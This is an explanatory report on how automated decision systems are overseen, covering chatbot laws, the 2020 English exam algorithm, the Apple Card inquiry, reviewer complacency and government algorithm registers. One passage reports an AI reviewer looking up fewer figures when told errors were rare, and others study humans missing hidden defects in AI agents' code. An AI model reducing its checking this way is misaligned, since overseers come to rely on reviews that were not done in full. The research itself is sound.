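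Attention and sympathy best explain why so many states passed chatbot laws. Cost and complexity explain more of what happened to back-office rules, because Colorado and the EU both cut or postponed the duties that were hardest to carry out. The evidence is too limited to say how much each factor contributed. A useful test would be how lawmakers respond to a well-documented death or bankruptcy caused by back-office software in a state already considering a bill.

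### Who checks whether chatbot companies comply?

The chatbot laws are binding rules, so they count as oversight, but most of them provide for little inspection. Starting in July 2027, companies in Colorado must send the attorney general an annual report on how they respond to users who mention suicide or self-harm, and the state will publish these reports. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), an official estimate of the law's cost, allows for no extra staff or money because the work consists of collecting and publishing the reports.

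Companies write their own annual reports. To test one, an inspector would want to read a sample of conversations and check whether the chatbot had followed the protocol. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2026) to the state's bill would have made companies keep for at least two years any conversation flagged as breaking the rules, and show it to the attorney general on request. The House rejected the amendment on 20 April. Without such a duty, the attorney general may find during an investigation that the company has already deleted the evidence.

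The back-office law received slightly more resources. Its budget assumes another 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days of work a week, at a cost of $46,190 in the first year. Colorado's attorney general enforces both laws. Two days a week would not be enough to inspect even a small share of the state's employers, landlords and lenders, so enforcement will depend on complaints. According to Crenshaw, the office also plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. In October EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules under both laws.

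Relying on complaints should work better for chatbots than for hiring or lending software, because parents can send the attorney general a copy of the conversation. In California, a user harmed by a violation can also sue the company.

The attorneys general who sued OpenAI may learn more from their lawsuits than the annual reports will contain. If the cases proceed, the states can ask the court to make the company produce internal test results, emails and user records. The court can also order the company to change its product. Lawsuits are a demanding form of oversight, but they are slow and begin only after an attorney general suspects serious harm.

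The EU has given chatbots a regulator with stronger powers. Under the 2026 Regulation, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The Office can order a company to provide access to a system and explain how it works. Without waiting for a complaint, its staff can enter business premises, copy records and question employees. How often they will do so depends on the Office's budget and staff, which should be adequate under the Regulation, though it sets no amount.

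National authorities will remain responsible for most back-office systems. The AI Office does not supervise software that a benefits agency buys from a company that built it on someone else's model. The national authority will supervise it once the duties for high-risk systems begin, if the government has set up that authority by then.

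## When does attention produce backlash instead of better oversight?

Public attention helped produce the chatbot laws, but it can also make an organisation abandon a system before anyone establishes what is wrong with it. In August 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, withdrew its grading algorithm four days after students received their A-level results. When Apple Card customers alleged sex discrimination in November 2019, New York's financial regulator instead spent 16 months examining how the bank that issued the card made its decisions.

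### How the exam algorithm set grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual had advised holding them with social distancing, but the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told it to calculate grades instead and to keep them broadly in line with earlier years. The grades mattered most to A-level students, who are usually 18 and need particular results to take up university places.

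Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that for larger classes the algorithm used only the ranking. It started from the A-level grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject over the previous three years, then adjusted them if the current students had done better or worse in their earlier exams. The predicted share of students who would reach a given grade or higher was

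$$P = c + r\,(q - p)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the school's past students who reached that grade. The term $q$ is the share of current students expected to reach it, based on national data and their earlier exam results, and $p$ is the same figure for past students. The term $r$ reduces the adjustment when many students had no earlier results on record.

In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's past students had achieved a B or better, $q$ was 43.7%, $p$ was 38.3% and $r$ was 0.89, so the prediction for current students was 47.5%. Of the 35 current students, the top 17 in the teachers' ranking got at least a B, subject to a final adjustment of national standards. The student ranked 18th got a C regardless of the quality of her own work.

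This method could fail a brilliant student at a school with weak past results. Ofqual (2020) estimated that the problem affected about 0.2% of grades, but could not tell in advance which ones to change, so it relied on appeals.

A school's history is also a poor guide when only a few students take a subject. Ofqual therefore calculated an average class size $n$ from this year's entries and the total for the past years:

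$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{now}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)$$

If $n$ was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the algorithm ignored those grades, and in between it mixed them with its own. A class of 8 with 24 past students had an $n$ of 12, so the teachers' grades got a weight of 30%.

Small classes gained because teachers graded generously, proposing an A or A* for 37.7% of A-level entries, compared with the 25.2% that had earned one in 2019. Under the algorithm, the share of students with an A or A* rose by 13.3 percentage points in German, which schools often teach in small groups, and by 0.8 in maths. The share rose by 4.7 points at private schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual knew about this advantage but found no way to remove it.

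The algorithm lowered about 281,000 (39.1%) of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had proposed. It lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. It raised just over 2%.

### Four days in August

Students received their results on 13 August, and many learned that their teachers had proposed higher grades. This gave them a second answer to compare with the official one, which benefit claimants rarely have. The students also got the news on the same morning, already knew one another and could lose a university place within days, and they were soon protesting in the streets.

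Scotland had dropped a similar model two days earlier. Williamson responded by promising that students in England could use their mock exam results to appeal. According to the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Ofqual published rules for these appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August, after agreeing them with Williamson's office, but Williamson phoned that evening to object. Ofqual's board met at about 10 pm and took the rules down, and on Sunday it decided to abandon the algorithm. On Monday, Ofqual's chair announced that students would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the algorithm's (Taylor, 2020, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*).

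The Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked on 14 August for a formal review of the models used across the UK. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that all four UK nations' models had failed to win public confidence. It said the regulators had sought too little outside technical criticism, had not fully explained how uncertain the results were, and had done little to check individual grades before releasing them. But the Office declined to judge whether any regulator had performed well or badly, and its report came after the government had ruled out algorithms for the following year's grades.

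The withdrawal was a backlash in the sense that it came before any independent finding, but Ofqual already knew about the small classes and the misjudged students.

Whether the algorithm had treated poorer students unfairly remained in dispute. Robert Halfon, who chaired the committee, pointed out that it had cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for poorer students and 8.3 points for better-off ones. Ofqual replied that these figures used the teachers' proposals as the baseline, and that the gap between rich and poor had not widened compared with actual results in earlier years. Both claims can be true if teachers had been more generous to poorer students. Ofqual had an interest in defending its work, but its baseline is the better one for judging whether the algorithm had made inequality worse than usual. Students understandably cared more about losing the grades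 their teachers had proposed.

### The Apple Card investigation

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and the bank decided who could have one and how much they could borrow. On 7 November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders then described a similar gap. Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands', and it scrapped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing.

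New York's regulator already supervised Goldman Sachs's bank and had a unit that specialised in testing loan decisions for discrimination. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how the unit obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression analysis to compare women and men with equivalent credit characteristics and found that they had similar results.

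The investigators also read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and made the bank explain each complainant's result. Couples who shared their money often had different credit histories, and in some cases only one partner was named on the mortgage. The regulator found no violation of fair lending law, either through deliberate discrimination or neutral rules with an unlawful effect.

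Women and men could still have received different amounts of credit on average, despite this finding. Suppose every applicant with a strong credit history gets a limit of $10,000 and every applicant with a weak one gets $2,000. If 60% of men and 40% of women have strong histories, the average limit is $6,800 for men and $5,200 for women. A regression that accounts for credit history would find no gap. The regulator acknowledged that past discrimination can affect credit scores even when lenders obey the law.

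The regulator also criticised Goldman Sachs, which it thought had rushed the launch and had not prepared for surprised customers. US credit law makes lenders explain refusals, but it didn't require the bank to explain a low limit to someone it had accepted, and customer service staff could not do so. Although the investigation did not confirm the original accusation, it led to specific improvements. Goldman Sachs and Apple published more about how they assessed applications and started a programme to help rejected applicants improve their credit. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had joined and nearly 5,000 had been approved for a card.

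### Vivid stories and bad priorities

In "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explained how attention can distort regulation. They started from the psychological finding that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. A vivid story therefore makes a danger seem common, and people repeat the story, which makes it even easier to remember. Some join in because they assume others know more, while some who have doubts stay quiet for fear of seeming callous. Politicians then act on the widely discussed danger, which may be smaller than a little-known one. Kuran and Sunstein recommended that experts with some protection from public pressure assess the evidence first.

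The Apple Card posts show how such a process could mislead people. Suppose 20,000 married couples applied, and in 2,000 of them one spouse got a far higher limit. If the software had no bias, the husband would have the higher limit in about 1,000 of those couples and the wife in the other 1,000. After a famous post about a wife's low limit, couples with the same experience have a reason to add their own, while couples with the opposite experience probably won't bother. Readers could then see hundreds of accurate stories about wives with low limits and wrongly conclude that the software is biased against women.

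But a vivid complaint may be correct, as with Robodebt. Expert assessment helped little in that case because an official misled the Ombudsman. Kuran and Sunstein's argument supports checking whether public alarm is justified before making a permanent rule, but it gives much less reason to keep a system running during the check.

### When quick withdrawal is the right choice

Suspending a system makes sense if keeping it running during an investigation would do more harm than replacing it. In August 2020, even a month-long investigation would have come too late for students who needed university places. Williamson (2020), in *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, said that appeals could not reasonably resolve so much unfairness. Teachers had already proposed a grade for every student, so a replacement was ready.

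The same test leads to a different answer for the Apple Card. A low credit limit was annoying but easy to raise later, and nearly all the people who complained to the regulator had good access to credit elsewhere. Suspending new applications would have inconvenienced far more people. Robodebt is the clearest case for stopping first, since the government could have gone back to asking employers for payslips while lawyers settled whether averaging was legal.

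Replacing the exam algorithm also caused problems. At least 37.7% of A-level grades were an A or better, up more than 12 percentage points in a year. Students whose teachers graded strictly were at a disadvantage to those whose teachers graded generously. Ofqual warned that the next year's students would have to compete with this group for the same opportunities.

The withdrawal may have discouraged other uses of statistics. In January 2021 Williamson promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation feared that public bodies would avoid useful models to avoid a similar reaction, though it did not measure whether they had.

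Ofqual came to think that no better algorithm would have satisfied people. Taylor gave the committee the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss it because their exams went badly. The algorithm had to choose those 200 without an exam. A student who gets a B after a bad exam has at least had the chance to do better. If people mainly objected to losing that chance, fixing the formula for small classes would not have satisfied them, and dropping the algorithm was a reasonable correction.

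### Experiments on errors and outrage

Laboratory evidence suggests that people quickly give up on software after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students had done. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model alongside the true results, one made its own forecasts and saw the results, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

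The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies. Participants who had seen it perform were still less likely to choose it, even those who had watched it outperform a human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. It also notes that other researchers cite the 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey as if it were about algorithms in general, when it is about the effect of seeing one err. A later experiment, *Watch Me Improve* (Berger and colleagues, 2021), fits both results. Participants relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know, but relied less on the algorithm once they had seen both kinds make errors. Evidence that the algorithm was learning offset this effect. *Overcoming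 Algorithm Aversion*, also by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. A-level students could not change the algorithm's prediction before it became their grade.

People seem to be more forgiving of discrimination by software than by a person. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring, with over 3,900 participants in Canada, Norway and the US, as Gaskell reports in *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because they did not think a machine could be motivated by prejudice. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable, and Bigman and colleagues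 suggest this could weaken collective action against discrimination.

Dietvorst's participants were harsher on algorithms than on people and Bigman's were more lenient, but the two sets of experiments measured different reactions. Dietvorst's participants had money at stake and were deciding whose forecasts to rely on, so accuracy mattered and motives did not. Bigman's were judging wrongdoing, for which motives matter a great deal. Someone could easily stop trusting a hiring program while feeling little anger at the company that used it.

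If people react in both ways outside the laboratory, organisations will face strong pressure to drop a faulty program and weaker pressure to explain why they chose it. The British prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed the 2020 results on a "mutant algorithm", although Ofqual said it had worked as intended. But software does not always protect the people in charge from blame, and students who had lost grades were furious with Williamson as well as the algorithm. Bigman's participants only read about harm to strangers, and although they were less outraged by the algorithm, they may still have been angry about it.

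### What turns attention into scrutiny

New York's regulator could test the Apple Card accusation because it had a legal right to the bank's data and had staff who knew how to analyse it. The SEC had similar advantages in the Knight Capital case. The Office for Statistics Regulation relied on public documents and meetings with the exam regulators. These sources were better suited to reviewing public confidence than to finding faults.

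A specific accusation also helps attention lead to better oversight. For example, data can show whether women receive lower credit limits than men with the same credit history. Whether statistics about other people should ever determine a student's grade is a question for politicians and the public, and data can't settle it. The exam protesters raised this objection alongside complaints that data could test, including one about the advantage for small classes, and the withdrawal addressed them all at once.

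Investigators also need time. Goldman Sachs gave them some by changing its appeals rule and raising the two best-known credit limits, so customers didn't have to wait 16 months for the most obvious improvements. Ofqual had no comparable temporary fix after Williamson rejected its appeal rules.

Finally, organisations are more likely to withdraw a system when they lose little by doing so. Teachers' grades cost the government little, and families in every constituency wanted them. Ending Robodebt, by contrast, meant giving up expected savings for the sake of people with little political influence. The strength of the evidence against a system may therefore matter less than who complains and how much the organisation would lose by giving in.

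These conditions come from a few cases that differ in many other ways, so they are plausible explanations rather than a tested rule. They suggest that an organisation can stop a system and still examine it, by suspending it immediately, keeping the code and records, and giving an independent investigator access to them before deciding whether to use it again.

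## Do the people who supervise automated systems grow complacent?

Public pressure on an automated system usually builds after it has harmed people. Until then, an organisation mostly relies on its own staff to catch the software's mistakes, and the law often does too. Barot (2024) notes in *Human supervision and decision-support systems* that the EU AI Act expects human overseers to be able to detect errors, depart from the software's output or stop it. Laboratory experiments since the early 1990s suggest that many people do this badly. Evidence from workplaces is more mixed, and some officials ignore the software rather than defer to it.

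### How researchers measure complacency and bias

Automation complacency means monitoring a system less because it seems to work. Automation bias means giving the system's output too much weight, even when other evidence contradicts it. A biased reviewer can miss a problem because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission) or follow wrong advice (an error of commission). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that the two overlap and that both depend heavily on attention. Both affect experts as well as beginners.

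To measure complacency, researchers make the automation fail and count how many failures people notice. To measure bias, they often ask people for a judgement, show them the software's advice, and count how many switch from a right answer to a wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the second method to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and acknowledges that the method captures only errors of commission.

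In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so experts must have followed wrong advice more than 7% of the time when they received it. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

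### The 1993 experiment

The classic test of complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), used a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch themselves. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, through four 30-minute sessions. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

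After about 20 minutes, people whose routine stayed constant detected about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for people whose routine kept changing. Some of the people with a constant routine had the less reliable one, so high reliability alone cannot explain the result. People seem to have seen no reason to keep checking a routine that stayed the same.

When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. Complacency therefore appeared only when they also had other work to attend to, as an official with a backlog of claims does.

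### One error in 1,000 cases

Most back-office software fails much less often than even the more reliable routine, which missed about one malfunction in eight. Suppose a reviewer checks 40 cases a day, or about 10,000 a year, and the software gets one case in every 1,000 wrong. She will get about ten errors a year, or one every five weeks. If she approved everything unread, she would still be right 99.9% of the time. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she spends about 167 hours on checks for each error she could find.

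Experience will also teach her to doubt herself. Suppose she queries 80% of the wrong cases and 2% of the right ones. In 1,000 cases, the expected number of queries is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 999 \approx 20.8$$

About 20 of these are false alarms, so the software is right in 96% of the cases she queries. She rarely hears about the errors she missed, because that usually takes a successful complaint.

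People miss rare things even without software to rely on. In "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Checking less when errors are rare may be a sensible use of time, and AI reviewers do it too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts for wrong financial figures. It looked up about seven fewer figures per draft when told that 3% of drafts contained an error, although the true share was 30%. Whether 167 hours is too long to spend finding one error depends on how much harm the error would do. A claimant who would lose her income might think the time well spent, but she doesn't set the reviewer's workload.

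### Recent experiments on reviewing AI

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote short programs. Some programs had a defect that the automatic tests didn't reveal, and the instructions warned that passing the tests did not prove a program correct. In the first round, participants fixed only 10 of 36 hidden defects. They seldom realized they had missed one, and in 79% of the failures across both rounds they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Skilled programmers caught more defects, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

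More informative displays may not help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people accepted 68% of correct advice with the simplest display and 77% with the richest. They rejected 44% of wrong advice with the simplest and 35% with the richest, though this drop may be due to chance. The richer display apparently made people agree with the AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested a display that spelled out an AI agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

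Reviewers also find some kinds of error much harder to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants correctly judged 82% of the figures with mistyped digits, but only 31% of those that broke one of the definitions in the instructions. The second kind of error resembles the fault in Robodebt, which applied a wrong rule with correct arithmetic, so a reviewer who checked only whether the numbers matched would approve every case.

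### Caseworkers who kept their own decisions

Researchers rarely get to watch officials use a risk score on real cases. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings at which caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, decided which of 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of being removed from home within two years.

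These teams discussed each report and reached an initial decision before looking at the score. The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, and both scores were high. Caseworkers considered mid-range scores useless. When a score differed from their judgment, they usually explained it away, often by saying that it was based on old records and not the new report. The software did not, in fact, use the details of the current allegation, but caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their judgment.

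The caseworkers did not defer to the software, but the study did not establish which decisions were right, so it does not show that they supervised the software well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A team that dismissed a score of 19 may have noticed something the software missed, or may have left a child in danger.

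Another trial suggests that ignoring risk scores can do harm. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors received a risk score along with the usual records, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Decisions about lower-risk children changed little.

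The effects of risk-scoring tools across whole agencies can be small. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) found in data from 121 counties that adopting these tools reduced the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment by around 1%.

### Why field and laboratory results differ

Timing probably explains part of the difference. The Douglas County teams had made a decision before they saw the score, whereas the Northampton supervisors received the score with the case records. Barot describes an experiment in which bad advice made doctors' diagnoses worse whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. The doctors may have followed the advice because they had not yet formed a view, rather than because they trusted machines.

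Expertise and stakes also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias used paid online workers, who benefit from finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing their usual work found weak or no bias, but the pathology experiment shows that experts can also show automation bias.

Officials may defer more to automated systems as experienced colleagues leave. At a child abuse hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the risk scores more closely than those of senior staff who had done the job before the software arrived. The Douglas County recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, so they can't show what happens after years of routine use. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were filming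 them.

The software's role may be the most important difference. A caseworker has to make a decision whatever the score is. A reviewer of flagged fraud cases may only have to approve a decision the software has already drafted, and disagreeing takes extra work. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct value themselves. This happens outside the laboratory too, since many of the false fraud findings from Michigan's MiDAS system had involved staff.

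Laboratory studies may understate complacency. More than half of the figures that Beck and colleagues used to measure performance were wrong, so participants could find errors without months of patient checking. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight for being either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

### Do reviewers check more when someone checks them?

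In the best-known test of accountability, also a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions ("Accountability and Automation Bias", 2000). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability among the things that affect how strong automation bias is.

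Accountability can make reviewers defer more to the software if their managers treat it as the standard. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". Barot argues that an official who follows the software can say that it was wrong, but one who overrides it has to answer for the result alone. An audit that counts how often staff depart from the software will therefore encourage deference, while rechecking a sample of cases from the original evidence gives staff a reason to think for themselves.

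Feedback may help. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their first three programs had performed, and the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this rise, because every participant got the feedback. Alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Beck and colleagues found no lasting effect from showing people three wrong figures at the start, and none from offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth.

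Warnings seem to work better when they are selective. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% when people saw arguments against the AI's advice only if their trust was high. Showing the arguments every time helped less.

People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, and one remedy is to add known errors to the cases they review. Airport security software already inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. The experiment tested visual search, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for benefit files.

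Seeding, which means adding invented errors to a reviewer's cases, would at least measure what share of errors reviewers catch. If a manager adds 100 invented errors to a reviewer's 10,000 cases and she catches 80, her true catch rate is probably between 72% and 88%. The ten or so real errors could not provide this estimate, because nobody knows how many of them she missed. The invented cases have to look real, and staff must remove them before anyone receives a letter.

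No experiment appears to have tested whether officials check software more carefully when their decisions are published. Publicity made US employers follow safety rules more closely, but those employers could find out what they were doing wrong. A reviewer who feels sure of her work may not realise she has anything to improve.

### When one reviewer reassures everyone else

A human reviewer can make the rest of the organisation less careful. Suppose the supplier's tests, the reviewer and an auditor would each catch 80% of errors, independently of one another. Only 0.8% would get past all three. If each relies on the others and catches just 40%, the share that escapes is

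$$0.6^3 = 21.6\%$$

That is slightly worse than a single careful check, which would miss 20%. The real miss rate could be higher, because reviewers who see the same misleading file tend to make the same mistake. The 2010 review found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second signature may achieve little.

Many organisations depend on this kind of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Barot explains that in the SCHUFA case, bank staff had consistently followed the credit score, so their involvement was not meaningful. A court can discover this after a customer sues, but a manager who sees only the approvals can't tell whether staff considered each decision carefully or approved it out of habit.

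The EU AI Act tries to prevent the problem partly by requiring that overseers know about automation bias. This is unlikely to be enough, since the 2010 review concluded that training and instructions do not prevent this bias.

Giving people different things to check is more promising. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) illustrates this with hiring software. One team looks for problems with individual applications, such as a poor recording or an accent the software misheard. A second team watches for shifts in the scores of groups of applicants, and a third decides whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Each team must report its findings to the others. The first team could not detect a pattern of bias however alert it was, so the second has no reason to assume that someone else has already done its work. The proposal is an untested framework, and it requires an organisation to pay for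 more reviewers when it may have bought the software to employ fewer.

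## Do public registers and published audits bring scrutiny?

Outsiders could catch some errors that an organisation's own reviewers miss, but only if they know which systems to look at. Some governments have therefore set up algorithm registers, which are public lists of the automated systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one, and Canada and the UK now have national registers. New York City requires private employers to publish the results of a bias audit if they use certain hiring software.

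### One entry in Canada's register

The Canadian government released its first federal AI register in November 2025. According to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), the main fields of an entry include the system's name, purpose, main users, status, capabilities, data sources and results, as well as who runs it and who built it. An entry also names any "personal information banks" involved, which are government-held collections of personal records.

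One entry describes Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, a program the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. A fuzzy search finds near matches as well as exact ones, so it can connect a traveller to a record that spells her name differently. According to the entry, the program indexes, scores and ranks records from several datasets. It draws on 28 personal information banks, more than any other system in the register.

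A traveller whom officers keep stopping could learn from this entry that software may be the reason. She could not learn how officers review a match. Das and colleagues point out that a flag might be a suggestion, a trigger for compulsory screening or an informal guide. The difference matters because most flags from this kind of search can be wrong even if the program is fairly accurate. Suppose that a million travellers include 100 whom the agency wants to stop, and that a program flags 90 of them and 0.5% of everyone else. The share of flags that are correct is

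$$\frac{90}{90 + 0.005 \times 999{,}900} \approx 1.8\%$$

If officers interview every flagged traveller, they will interview 5,000 innocent people. They can dismiss most of these wrong flags in seconds by first comparing each traveller's date of birth with the record.

### What the other entries leave out

Das and colleagues examined the register's entries for all 409 systems. They counted the answers in fields such as status and supplier, then classified the written descriptions by how each presented the software, the organisation around it and the judgement of its staff. They studied only the entries, so their findings do not show how well the systems work. They also did not measure how often two readers would classify a description the same way.

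The register reveals a lot of back-office software. About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public. The entries also show which suppliers agencies rely on most, such as Microsoft, which provided 46 of the systems. An auditor who found a fault in one supplier's product could use the register to look for other agencies that had bought it.

Readers learn much less about what can go wrong. About a quarter of entries do not specify the system's data, and few explain how staff learn to interpret its output. Descriptions of pilot projects often acknowledge uncertainty, but many other descriptions emphasise accuracy or speed, or mention no limitations. The form's design may partly explain this, since Das and colleagues list no field for an error rate or the number of successful appeals.

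Some systems may be missing from the register. It lists only 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications into summaries, and immigration lawyers worry that officers rely on these instead of reading the full file. Chinook does not appear in the register under that name. The department says it is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI, so it might not belong in an AI register even if it strongly affects decisions.

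Canada also requires federal agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 government tools had public assessments, though some of those tools may not have needed one.

### Visa applicants and the official assessment

The immigration department published an assessment of the software that sorts applications for temporary resident visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares this assessment and an official peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

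According to the assessment, the software sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer must still check whether those applicants are admissible, and only officers can refuse anyone. The peer reviewers praised the department for using a decision tree, a model that applies a series of simple tests and so is easy to inspect. The department rated the system's overall impact as moderate, the second of four levels, and said it had "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. But only nine of the 65 questions about risk asked for a long written answer, and many of the supporting documents are not public.

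The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration and used software to group them by topic. About 5% of the posts fell into the three topics specific to temporary visas. Applicants in these posts mostly tried to work out why an officer had refused someone, how long they would have to wait, or when and how to apply. One wrote about a friend who had been refused a transit visa for lack of money, although he had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others wondered whether having a US visa would help.

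Das and colleagues identify three gaps between the documents and the posts. Reviewers found the model easy to interpret, while applicants still had to guess how much money was enough. The department described uniform rules, but applicants suspected that nationality and place of application made a difference. The department treated the system's effects as moderate and reversible, whereas a delay could mean a pregnant woman's parents arrived too late to help her.

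These gaps don't prove that publishing the assessment was useless, because the posts rarely discussed the software and the study did not examine whether applicants had read the assessment. Officers made the refusals that people complained about, so applicants might have been just as confused without any software. The study does show that a department can document its model carefully and still leave applicants' main questions unanswered.

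The assessment also gives little detail about how the sorting affects waiting times. Automatic approvals might free officers to handle difficult cases sooner, or difficult cases might wait longer because simple ones go ahead of them. The department could help settle this by publishing each group's waiting times from before and after it introduced the software.

### The UK's transparency standard

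The UK government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, according to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). For each tool, a public body completes a template and publishes the record online. Records must cover the decision process, human oversight, technical details and risks, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets public bodies withhold information that might harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game the system.

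Few public bodies took part while the standard was voluntary. The government began making it compulsory for central departments in 2024, and the number of records rose from six to 59 in the year to May 2025. The number had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, a separate collection of the records, contains 136 from 73 public bodies.

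Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. But departments compiled their own lists, so a tool that nobody recognised as an algorithm would not count as missing. The publication target also excluded tools identified after March and those of arm's-length bodies, which operate at some distance from ministers. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the country's largest working-age benefit, accounts for six of Tesseract's 136 records. Outsiders cannot tell whether six is close to the full number without an independent search of the department's software.

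The records cover very different kinds of software. One describes the Met Office's weather supercomputer, and another describes a program that automatically issues energy bill rebates. A third describes software that helps officials choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit for routine inspections.

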